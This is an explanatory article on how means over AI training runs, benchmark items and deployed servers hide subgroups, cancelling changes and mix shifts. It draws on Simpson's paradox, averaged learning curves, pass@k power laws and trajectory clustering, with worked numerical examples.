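# How averages over many AI runs and deployments hide differences, and how to find them

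## What does an average over many runs leave out?

A laboratory may train the same AI model several times, test each version on thousands of questions, and serve the finished system to customers from many machines. Most of what outsiders learn about such a system is an aggregate, such as a benchmark score or a weekly error rate, made by summing or averaging over the training runs, questions or machines. Even when an average is calculated correctly, very different sets of results can produce it, so a reader who has only the average cannot work out the results behind it.

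The averages are over items, runs or deployed copies. An item is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation, and benchmark accuracy is usually a mean over items. A run is one complete training of a model, or one complete attempt by a system at an evaluation or at a single item in it. A deployed copy is one installation of a system in use, on a particular server or for a particular customer.

Runs can differ even when nobody has changed anything between them. Training starts from random numbers and takes its data in random order, and a language model picks each next word partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed, the number that determines these random choices, brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied agents, which are models that work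 through a task by taking actions such as editing files. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. They add that most papers report one run per task.

Some of this variation is chance, and some is heterogeneity, which means lasting differences between units beyond what chance variation within each unit produces. If one server fails 2% of its requests week after week and another fails 10%, the servers are heterogeneous. They probably aren't if both fail about 5% and the one that fails more often changes from week to week. Telling these cases apart requires a trajectory, the ordered record of one unit over time, such as a loss curve, a series of daily scores or an agent's sequence of actions.

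### One mean, many populations

Suppose half of a system's runs score 90% and the other half score 10%. The mean is 50%, so a buyer who expects that score would be off by 40 points on every run. The mean would also be 50% if every run scored 50%, or if the scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

Statisticians call the split population a mixture because it contains several groups, each with its own distribution. It is also bimodal, with two separate peaks and little or nothing between them. Here, a group means a set of units that share a behaviour or a cause, not just similar scores.

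A model's mean score can be far from the score of any single run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work in ordinary business software and resets the software to an identical state before each run. On one task, the same model's three runs ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. On an expense-reimbursement task, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, so its mean was 0.30, which is 0.20 away from the closest run. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three runs of that task, so its mean equals the score of every run. Three runs are too few to establish that Gemini's attempts fall into two groups, but they are enough to show that 0.30 is a poor forecast of its next score.

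### Variance within groups and between them

The split case also gives the simplest route to a formula that the study of heterogeneity depends on. Write y for a run's score, m for the mean of all runs, and m_g for the mean of the run's own group. The distance from a run to the overall mean breaks into two steps:

y − m = (y − m_g) + (m_g − m)

Square both sides and average over all runs. The squares of the two steps survive. The cross-term, 2(y − m_g)(m_g − m), drops out, because m_g − m is constant inside a group while the distances y − m_g average to zero there, by the definition of a mean. What is left is the law of total variance:

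total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group means

With half the runs at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the between part is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16. If every run scores exactly its group's mean, the within part is zero. If the runs instead vary around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, the within part is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the difference between groups accounts for about 98% of the total variance. The population in which all runs vary around 0.5 with the same standard deviation has the same overall mean, but its total variance is only 0.0025.

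The law of total variance holds for any grouping, even an arbitrary one. If you split evenly spread scores at their midpoint, the variance between the two halves is 75% of the total, although the population contains no real groups. A large between-group share is evidence of real groups only when the groups are defined by something other than the scores.

Pass/fail scores from a single attempt per item also can't show whether the probability of success varies between items. Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest. The between part is again 0.16, and the within part, the variance of a single pass/fail outcome, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total is 0.25. If every item is instead a coin flip, the between part is zero and the within part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total is also 0.25. However many items the evaluation contains, its scores can't distinguish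 the two systems unless they attempt the same items repeatedly.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) build their method on this separation. In their example, an agent meets one task three-quarters of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2, and meets another a quarter of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its mean success rate is 0.35, which differs from its rate on either task. More attempts make the estimate for each task more precise but don't change the difference between tasks. Wang applies the same law to test questions, using "data variance" for variance due to differences between questions and "prediction variance" for variance due to a model's changing answers to one question.

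How much each part matters has to be measured, and it varies by task. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated the two parts for a set of language models. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, highlights two tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83%, word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question, but their performance differed more from question to question. The logic task showed the reverse. The 83% average doesn't show this difference, but a developer who wants to fix the failures would look for particular questions the models often get wrong in the table task and for unstable answers in the logic task.

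Lasting differences sometimes account for less of the variation than differences between repeated runs. On all nine metrics in *EVA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of voice agents, scores varied more between repeated trials of the same scenario than between scenarios. Differences between scenarios accounted for anywhere from near zero to 31% of the total variance, depending on the metric. This share is called the intraclass correlation, and it can also mislead. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to compare agent configurations and warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between the tasks as differences between the configurations, which makes the pooled figure higher than the value for any single task.

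### Movements that cancel

An average can also hide what happens when a developer changes a system. The change in the mean is the average of the changes on individual items, and these can have opposite signs. If half the items gain 20 points and half lose 20, the mean stays the same, and someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that nothing had happened.

Milletarì and Kundu report a case in which gains and losses on individual tasks partly cancelled out in the average. They compared one open model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, on 507 tasks from five business settings. In banking support, the mean success rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624, with 69 tasks improving, 28 getting worse and 7 staying the same. Over all five settings, the observed rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. Many of these changes are surely noise, since an approximate 95% interval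 excluded zero for only 164 of them, counting both gains and losses. The count of 126 therefore overstates the real losses. Still, the average gain does not mean that every task improved, and a customer whose work consists of tasks that got worse would be worse off with the further-trained model.

Cancellation can also hide a side effect completely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it worse on others. The pooled analysis found no such effect, but separating ambiguous contexts from the rest revealed significant losses for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

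### When the mix changes

A mean can also rise when no part of the system has improved, or fall when no part has got worse. A hypothetical service that receives easy and hard requests, and runs on two versions of a model, can show how this happens.

| Requests | Version 1: number | Version 1: success | Version 2: number | Version 2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 90% | 500 | 94% |
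| Hard | 100 | 30% | 500 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 1,000 | 67% |

Version 2 is better on easy requests and better on hard ones, and its overall success rate is 17 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox: a comparison that holds inside every group reverses when one pools the groups. The cause is the weighting. Easy requests make up 90% of version 1's average and only half of version 2's. Give version 1 the even mix and it would score 60%, against 67% for version 2. Give version 2 the old mix and it would score 88.6%, against 84%. One can therefore read the fall of 17 points as a loss of 24 from the harder mix and a gain of 7 from the better model. (Taken in the other order the figures are a gain of 4.6 and a loss of 21.6, so there is no unique split.)

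Deployed coding agents also get different mixes of tasks. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined pull requests, the proposed changes to code that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of fixes, and fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, a larger share than for any other agent. Devin's overall acceptance rate was well below OpenAI Codex's, but its rate on changes to tests was higher, at 64.7% against 59.6%. A reversal in one category is not the full paradox, and the five-point gap may be due to chance, since only 6 of the study's 64 comparisons within task types passed its corrected significance test. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026), which looks at merge outcomes and human collaboration in agents' pull requests, reports the full paradox, in which an association across all agents combined runs opposite to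 the associations within individual agents.

*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) explains, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that splitting by a variable can remove a distortion or introduce one, depending on what causes what, so the figures for each group are not always the right ones. In the invented service, the same table could have two explanations. If the hard requests came from a new customer, the mix has nothing to do with the model, and version 2 is the better one. But if version 2 gives muddled first answers, so that simple requests come back as confusing follow-ups which the log records as hard, then the worse mix is part of what version 2 did, and the 67% deserves attention.

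People are bad at recognizing Simpson's paradox even when they have all the numbers. Kievit and colleagues describe experiments on an admissions version of it in which participants correctly reported the success rates within each group and the difference in who applied where, but still based their conclusion on the pooled rate.

Detecting each of the three failures requires different records. To find groups that a mean hides, an analyst needs the spread of results across units at one time, and repeated attempts on each unit if the results are pass or fail. To find gains and losses that cancel out, the analyst needs results for the same units before and after a change. Finding a shift in the mix requires each group's share of the total, which a log of success rates may not include.

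### What labels miss

The usual way to look behind an average is to slice it into subsets by a known label, such as task type, server type or customer. Slicing takes little effort and often works. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sliced benchmark results by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs ranked in the opposite order in science and in a category of art and sports. The easy and hard requests above are slices too, and they resolve the paradox because somebody recorded which requests were which. Without that label, the service's owner would have seen only the two overall success rates and raised a false alarm.

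Slicing reveals only the differences that someone thought to label, and those may not include the one that matters. In Keller and colleagues' analysis of a science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the tested models. An analyst who sliced by those ratings would have concluded that difficulty hardly mattered.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that the missed cases often lacked a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset had labels for 14 diseases but none for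 drains. Once drains were labelled too, the score was 0.94 for patients who had one and 0.77 for those who did not. Patients with drains dominated the average because they made up 80% of the positive cases. They were already being treated, so the model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

Here the clue was visible in the image. With runs and deployed copies it may lie in the course of events, where no label describes it in advance. Two agents can fail the same task, one by misreading the request at the start and the other by looping over a broken tool for an hour. Both enter the average as a zero, and both carry the same task type and server name. Their trajectories differ from the first few steps. (Averaging whole trajectories is no remedy, since the average curve can have a shape that none of them has.)

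Kievit and colleagues sketch how such records could reveal groups that nobody had named. In their invented example, tennis players' performance shows no relation to their arousal, and plotting the two reveals nothing unusual. The researcher obtains each player's game statistics and uses an algorithm to sort the players by style. Performance rises with arousal among aggressive players and falls among defensive players, so the two trends cancel out when all the players are combined. The sets that such an algorithm produces are called clusters, and a cluster may or may not be a real group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the idea on their X-rays, clustering the images by the model's internal features. It worked rather well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. The same procedure found no meaningful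 separation in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, although a radiologist's labels had already shown that the model did much worse on one kind of abnormality than on others.

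## How can an average curve have a shape that none of its parts has?

A group's learning curve plots the group's average performance against practice. Psychologists noticed early that such a curve can misrepresent every learner in the group. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research for neuroscientists, traces this complaint to Krechevsky, who in the 1930s wanted researchers to study "the actual individual as an individual". According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, William Estes warned in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally can't show what the individual curves look like.

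Suppose ten people have to discover a hidden rule for sorting pictures. Each scores 50% by guessing until the rule comes to them and 100% from then on, and one more person discovers it in each of ten blocks of trials. The group's mean climbs in a straight line from 50% to 100%, 5 points a block, although nobody ever scored anything between the two. The line is really a count of how many people have found the rule so far. Its slope depends on how widely the moments of discovery are spread, and would be the same line if each discovery took a second or a minute. (Training runs of AI models can behave like this too, with sudden gains at different steps under a smooth average loss.)

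In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reexamined individual records from several standard experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. The group curves rose smoothly, but most individual animals went abruptly from the untrained level of responding to the trained level, often in what looked like a single step. They concluded that researchers can't estimate the rate of learning from such a group curve, and that it is better to record when each animal starts to respond.

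*Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, a later study, found that most bees began responding to the training signal early and kept responding, while some never responded. The group's average curve reached its maximum when, on average, 91.3% of the bees that would ever respond had started. Its height at that point was close to the share of bees that ever responded multiplied by how consistently those bees kept responding. For example, if 30% of bees never respond and the rest respond on 90% of trials, the curve levels off at 63%, even though no bee responds at that rate.

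But individual records don't always contain steps. Harris, at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of single rats learning to approach a food dispenser, as Gallistel and his colleagues had suggested. The rats often started responding late, but their responding then rose relatively gradually. Harris could fit each rat's data just as well with a model in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial but becomes visible only above a threshold. So even one animal's record may not show whether the underlying learning was sudden, and the same doubt applies to any system scored pass or fail.

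Repeating an experiment does not protect against this error, because a new sample from the same mixed population will have much the same mean. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes a study of decision making in which Liew and colleagues clustered people by their pattern of choices, and none of the clusters looked like the average. It warns that averaged patterns can be "robust and replicable, but ultimately meaningless".

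### Which curves keep their form

Estes also worked out which kinds of curve are safe to average. A curve keeps its form if the quantities that differ between individuals enter its formula only as added terms or multipliers. Suppose individual i follows

y_i(t) = a_i + b_i g(t)

where g is the same function for everybody. The average over individuals is the mean of the a's plus the mean of the b's times g(t). Straight lines therefore average to a straight line and logarithmic curves to a logarithmic curve, and the coefficients of the average are the average coefficients.

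Averaging can change a curve's shape when the quantity that differs between people is inside the function, such as the difficulty at which their errors start to rise. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives an example with five people of different ability, whose error rates rise equally fast as problems get harder but start to rise at different levels of difficulty. At any given difficulty, the slope of the mean curve is the mean of the five slopes. Since the five curves are steepest at different difficulties, the mean curve is never as steep as any one person's curve at its steepest. Using its slope to estimate how sharply a typical person starts to fail would therefore give too low a figure.

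Rates of learning also sit inside the function, and there averaging can change the type of curve altogether. Psychologists long disagreed about whether practice reduces errors exponentially or by a power law. Under an exponential law, each further hour removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Under a power law, removing that fraction takes a doubling of practice time, so progress gets slower and slower. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, proved that the second pattern can be an average of the first. They let each learner's error probability fall as e^(−μt), with a personal rate μ, and let the rates vary between learners according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers with a shape a and a scale b. The average error is then exactly

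(1 + bt)^(−a)

which is a power law. With a and b both equal to 1, half the errors remain after 1 unit of practice, a tenth after 9 units and a hundredth after 99.

The average slows down although none of the learners does. At the start, all the learners contribute to the decline. Later the fast learners make hardly any errors, so most of the remaining errors come from slow learners, and the average falls at the slow learners' pace.

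The average stays exactly exponential only when all the learners have the same rate. When the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow the upper half of a bell curve, the average still converges to a power law, and the curves differ visibly only near the start. Murre and Chessa also simulated small experiments with 20 rounds of learning each, and a power law fitted the group average better than an exponential once there were more than a few learners. They point out that averaging over items can also produce a power law, for example when one student learns a list of words of unequal difficulty. They don't claim that every power law arises this way, so a power law in averaged data could come from the averaging or from the individual curves themselves.

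A follow-up, *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023), finds that averaging also changes the shape of power laws, but not of logarithmic curves. It also examines whether geometric averaging, which averages the logarithms and then converts back, can preserve the shape. This works for exponential curves. The logarithm of each curve is −μt, where μ is the learner's rate, so the mean of the logarithms is minus the average rate times t, and converting back gives an exponential at the average rate. But one learner with zero errors makes the geometric mean zero for the whole group, and a teacher who wants to know how many mistakes the class will make needs the ordinary mean.

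### Repeated attempts at the same question

In an AI evaluation, the items can take the place of the learners. When a program can check the answers, for example by running tests on code, a model can attempt each item many times and needs to succeed only once. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds.

Two research groups reported in 2024 that when pass@k is averaged over items, the negative logarithm of that average falls as a power law, a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. Once most items are solved, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this should be surprising, because no single item can follow such a power law.

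Let p be the probability that one attempt at an item succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability of failure falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. An item with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of still being unsolved after 10 attempts and a 0.003% chance after 100.

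To get the average failure over a benchmark, one weights (1 − p)^k by f(p), the density of items at each value of p, and adds up:

average failure after k attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

If the items are spread evenly over all values of p, then f(p) = 1 and the integral is 1/(k + 1). Doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the failures, however many attempts the model has already made. If instead half the items have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, the average failure rate is 0.5 × 0.5^k + 0.5 × 0.99^k. The last column of the table shows a third benchmark, in which every item has p = 0.255, the average of 0.5 and 0.01.

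| Attempts (k) | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Half at p = 0.5, half at p = 0.01 | Every item at p = 0.255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 45% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.002% | practically 0 |

The second and third benchmarks have the same average success rate on a single attempt. A developer who put that average into the formula for pass@k would expect 5.3% of items to remain unsolved after ten attempts. On the split benchmark, 45% remain unsolved, because ten attempts solve nearly all the easy items but few of the hard ones.

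The split benchmark also shows how easy it is to mistake another curve for a power law. Between 10 and 100 attempts, its failure rate falls by a factor of about 2.5. A power law would repeat that factor over the next tenfold increase, bringing the rate down to about 7% at 1,000 attempts. The actual rate there is 0.002%, because every item has a p of at least 0.01 and a thousand attempts solve nearly all of them.

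### When the average is a power law

For large k, the average therefore depends mainly on how many items have a p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of items near zero behaves like C × p^(b−1), for some constant C. They also proved, under mild technical conditions, the converse that a power law in the average implies a density of this form.

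A rough argument explains the exponent. An item with p = 1/k has about a 37% chance of still being unsolved after k attempts. Items with a much larger p are mostly solved by then, and items with a much smaller p mostly aren't, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of items with p below 1/k. Adding up the density C × p^(b−1) from 0 to 1/k gives that share as (C/b) × k^(−b).

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact calculation. With z = pk, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z) for large k, and the integral becomes k^(−b) times C × ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz. The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on k, so the average failure is approximately C Γ(b) k^(−b). For evenly spread items, both C and b are 1 and the formula gives 1/k, which agrees with the exact 1/(k + 1) when k is large.

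The theorem assumes a continuous distribution of items, but a real benchmark has a finite number. If the model has some chance of solving every item, then with enough attempts the average failure rate falls exponentially at the rate set by the item with the lowest p. If some items are impossible for the model, the average levels off at their share of the benchmark. A power law on a real benchmark can therefore hold only over some range of k.

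### What the data show

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two existing datasets. In one, Pythia, a family of small open language models, attempted 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. In the other, several commercial models and one open model responded to 159 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing a model's safeguards. An attempt on HarmBench counts as a success when the safeguards fail. In both datasets, the average followed a power law for every model but one, while failure on each individual problem or prompt fell exponentially.

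The fitted exponents were all well below 1. For Pythia they ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. An exponent below 1 means the density of items keeps rising as p approaches zero, so the benchmark contains many problems that the model almost never solves. It also means progress is slow. Halving the quantity on the vertical axis takes about 6.5 times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.370, and about 36 times as many at 0.194.

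The exponential fall on individual problems is weaker evidence than it sounds. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated each problem's pass@k from two counts, the number of attempts n and the number of successes c, using the standard formula

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The formula gives the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success. Researchers use it because putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives results that are too low on average. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the simple method gives 41% and the formula gives 50%. But the formula ignores the order of the successes, and when n is much larger than k it produces a nearly exponential curve whatever the data. The better reason to believe in the exponential is that the mathematics data came from 10,000 independent attempts at each problem.

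The HarmBench attempts were less independent. The researchers who collected them drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped working on a prompt at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in an appendix that calling these attempts independent "is not fully correct", though they consider the correction minor.

The theorem describes what happens when few items remain unsolved, but some of the curves don't reach that point. For the smallest Pythia model, the fitted power law implies that even 10,000 attempts solve only about 26% of the problems. The curve still looks like a power law in that range, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

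The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, a small open model from Meta. On HarmBench, its average fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against it at least once within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no pile-up of prompts with a success probability near zero. The other models did have such a pile-up on the same benchmark. The distribution of p, and therefore the shape of the average curve, depends on both the model and the benchmark, so a tester can't assume that an exponent measured on one model applies to another.

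It is an open question why so many benchmarks have the right kind of density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a benchmark that produces a striking pattern.

### Forecasting from the distribution

Knowing the distribution of p lets a developer predict how a model would do with far more attempts than anyone has run. The usual method is to measure the average at several values of k, plot it against k with both axes on logarithmic scales, and extend a straight line through the points. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across items and use it to calculate the average for any k.

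The hardest items matter most and are the hardest to measure. After 1,000 attempts, an item with p = 0.0001 will probably show no successes, just like an item with p = 0.00001. The method groups such items together, counts how many fall below the limit of measurement, and chooses a distribution that puts the right share of items there while also matching the success rates of the others. For the mathematics and HarmBench data, this was a three-parameter curve called the scaled Kumaraswamy distribution. The scale was essential because the highest single-attempt success rate on most of these benchmarks was low, for example 1% or 10%.

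On artificial data, where the true exponent was known, the new method's relative error in the exponent was about ten times smaller than the straight line's. Equivalently, the new method needed between a hundred and ten thousand times less computation for the same accuracy. On the real data, the comparison showed only that the two methods roughly agree when both use all the attempts. It did not test forecasting. The forecast also depends on an assumption about the items with no successes. If some of them are impossible and the fitted curve treats them as very hard, it will predict progress that won't happen.

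Meir and colleagues use the same distribution to decide how to allocate a fixed number of attempts across a large pool of problems. They prove that it is better to make one attempt at a problem, then discard it if it is solved or move it to the back of the queue if it isn't, than to keep working on each problem until it is solved. When the exponent is below 1, working on each problem until it is solved takes an infinite expected number of attempts per problem, and the number of problems solved grows more slowly than the number of attempts. At an exponent of 0.37, 100 times as many attempts solve only about 5.5 times as many problems.

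On the split benchmark, working on each problem until it is solved takes an average of 2 attempts for an easy problem and 100 for a hard one, or 51 overall. Moving to a new problem after every attempt takes about 3.9 attempts per solved problem, as long as there are fresh problems in the queue. Moving on lowers the average by leaving the hard problems until later, and about 98% of the problems solved in that first pass are easy. It doesn't help someone who needs a particular hard problem solved.

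### Opposite trends that leave the average flat

Scores on different items can also move in opposite directions as models grow, so that their average stays flat. On some benchmarks, larger models do no better than smaller ones until their training computation passes a threshold, after which scores climb steeply. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. Wu and Lo (2024) argue in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that averaging produces the flat stretch.

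Wu and Lo tested 56 open models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and sorted the questions by difficulty into ten groups of equal size. They scored models on the probability they gave to the correct option, rescaled so that the listed options add up to 1, rather than counting right answers. The score is minus the squared distance between this probability and 1, so a perfect answer scores 0 and an even guess among four options scores −0.5625. A question's difficulty is its average score over all the models below the threshold, which Wu and Lo picked by eye at about 3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training for MMLU.

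Scores on the easiest questions rose with model size, then fell, then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell first and rose later. Below the threshold, these changes roughly offset each other, so the overall score hardly moved. Above it, scores on both groups improved and the average rose sharply. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six benchmarks, but not on three others where performance had improved steadily.

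They suggest that on the hard questions, models first learn something that leads them to the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks where heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the "not", and only 18% to the right one. A model has to understand the rest of the sentence to make this mistake, and has to improve further to stop making it.

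If the trends are real, they should help predict the threshold before any model reaches it. Wu and Lo built a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on this idea. It divides the questions into three groups and fits separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the threshold. It then extends both curves, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On an arithmetic benchmark, the standard curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

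The forecast relied partly on knowing how the larger models behave. The method fits a quadratic to the hard group and a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy one. According to an appendix, the choice between odd and even degrees reflects the knowledge that both groups improve above the threshold. The hard group's quadratic can only go up once it has passed its lowest point. When Wu and Lo tried degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group, or 7 for the easy one, the forecasts were poor. In practice, a forecaster would also lack the threshold, which was chosen by looking at the larger models.

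A more basic problem is that the small models' results are used both to sort the questions by difficulty and to plot the first part of the curve. A question can land in the hardest group because small models can't answer it, or because these particular models were unlucky. The larger models' results weren't used in the sorting, so that bad luck doesn't lower their scores. This is a familiar risk of choosing groups and testing them on the same data.

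A hypothetical case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 40 small models guess at random on thousands of equally hard four-option questions. Their accuracy will be roughly 13% on the tenth of questions with the worst results and roughly 37% on the tenth with the best. If larger models then guess at random on the same questions, accuracy on both groups will return to 25%. Models will therefore appear to improve by 12 points on the "hard" questions exactly at the threshold, even though all of them are guessing.

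Selection can't explain the whole result. It would make the easy group's score drop at the threshold, but the score rose, so that improvement is probably real and may be understated. Bad luck doesn't explain why accuracy in the hardest groups was close to zero, far below chance. Many models must have given the same wrong answers, as the heat question suggests. Selection alone also can't easily explain the early decline on hard questions, unless mid-sized models dominated the sorting and shared many of their mistakes.

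The later rise of the hard group is the doubtful part, and it also depends on the choice of score. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with plain accuracy, the hard groups fell and then stayed low, without a clear U-shape. They reply that accuracy doesn't change when a model assigns more probability to the right answer but still ranks a wrong one higher. With the models' raw probabilities instead of the rescaled ones, neither the arithmetic benchmark nor a Persian question-answering benchmark had any range in which larger models did worse. Their robustness checks vary the polynomials, the cutoff and the number of groups, but don't include scoring difficulty on some model families and drawing the curves from others, which would show how much of the rise comes from the sorting.

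## How are trajectories sorted into groups?

Wu and Lo could sort their questions by a single number, difficulty, but a trajectory contains many numbers, so anyone grouping trajectories must first decide what makes two of them alike. *Conditional Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence for Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, which represents each series in some form, measures the distance between each pair, and passes the distances to a clustering algorithm. Before running it, the analyst has to choose what to compare, and afterwards someone has to look at the clusters.

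Four invented runs, each measured at five steps, can illustrate the choices.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A and B rise, C and D fall, and a chart of the total is a flat line.

### A quick check on the total

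Ecologists meet the same problem when the number of animals in a region stays steady while individual species rise and fall. According to Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026), in *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, one of the two measures that ecologists use most is a synchrony index:

index = variance of the total / (sum of the individual standard deviations)²

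The denominator is the variance that the total would have if all the series moved in perfect synchrony, as *Functional diversity shapes the stability of reef fish biomass under global change* explains. The index is 1 for perfect synchrony and 0 for complete cancellation. The four runs have standard deviations of 1.41, 2.83, 1.41 and 2.83, which add up to 8.49, so the denominator is 8.49 squared, or 72. The variance of the total is 0, so the index is 0/72 = 0.

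A low index doesn't always mean that runs oppose each other. Gouhier, in *community.sync*, the documentation for a program that calculates the index, gives its value for S uncorrelated series as 1/S (strictly, this requires equal variances). A hundred independent servers would score 0.01, because independent ups and downs average out in any large total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics*, separate this averaging from real compensation in a closely related measure. The same split works for the index:

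index = (variance of total / sum of variances) × (sum of variances / squared sum of standard deviations)

The first factor is 1 for any number of independent runs, less than 1 if the runs tend to offset each other, and more than 1 if they tend to move together. It is 1 for the hundred servers and 0 for the four runs. In the grasslands that Zhao and colleagues studied, the total was steadier where there were more species, mainly because of averaging and not because some species made up for the losses of others.

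The mean correlation between pairs of runs is hard to interpret, though it may seem a simpler check. In the example, two pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have −1. The mean is −0.33, which seems weak but is the lowest possible for four series, because they can't all be opposites of one another. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* adds that the mean ignores differences in variance. If D fell from 1,000 to 200 instead of from 10 to 2, the mean correlation would still be −0.33, but the total would follow D almost exactly and the index would be 0.94.

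The synchrony index can miss opposed groups too. It is 0.25 for three runs like A and one like C, the same as for four independent runs with equal variances. It doesn't help with runs that stay flat at 90% or 10%, because they have no variance over time. Finding which runs belong together requires comparing individual runs.

### The unit and the scale

The analyst first has to choose what one trajectory represents. If a developer runs an agent ten times on each of 500 tasks, a trajectory could represent one of the 5,000 attempts, one of the 500 tasks or one of the ten passes through the benchmark. Clustering the attempts might separate those where the agent loops from those where it misreads the request, but it might also just group attempts at the same task. The analyst also has to choose how to measure time. Steps since the start suit a question about learning, while calendar time suits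 a search for a bug that hit many servers on the same day.

The next choice is whether to put the series on a common scale. The usual method, z-normalisation, subtracts each run's mean from its values and divides the results by that run's standard deviation. A and B both become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41, and C and D become the same numbers in reverse.

Normalising a series removes its level and scale. Two servers with failure rates around 2% and around 10% become identical if their rates fluctuate in the same way. A score that rises from 50.0% to 50.1% can become the same curve as one that rises from 10% to 90%, and if a run is nearly flat, its normalised curve is mostly magnified noise. *On time series clustering with k-means* (Holder, Bagnall and Lines, 2024) cites an influential paper's claim that two series must be normalised before any meaningful comparison, but calls the question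 open because the differences that matter may lie in the scale or the variance. An analyst who cares about the size of changes but not the level can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Measuring the distance between two runs

Euclidean distance squares the gap between two runs at each step, adds up the squares and takes the square root. For A and C the gaps are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the distance is √40, or about 6.3. For A and B the gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the distance is √55, or about 7.4. C is therefore the closest run to A on the raw values, even though it moves in the opposite direction.

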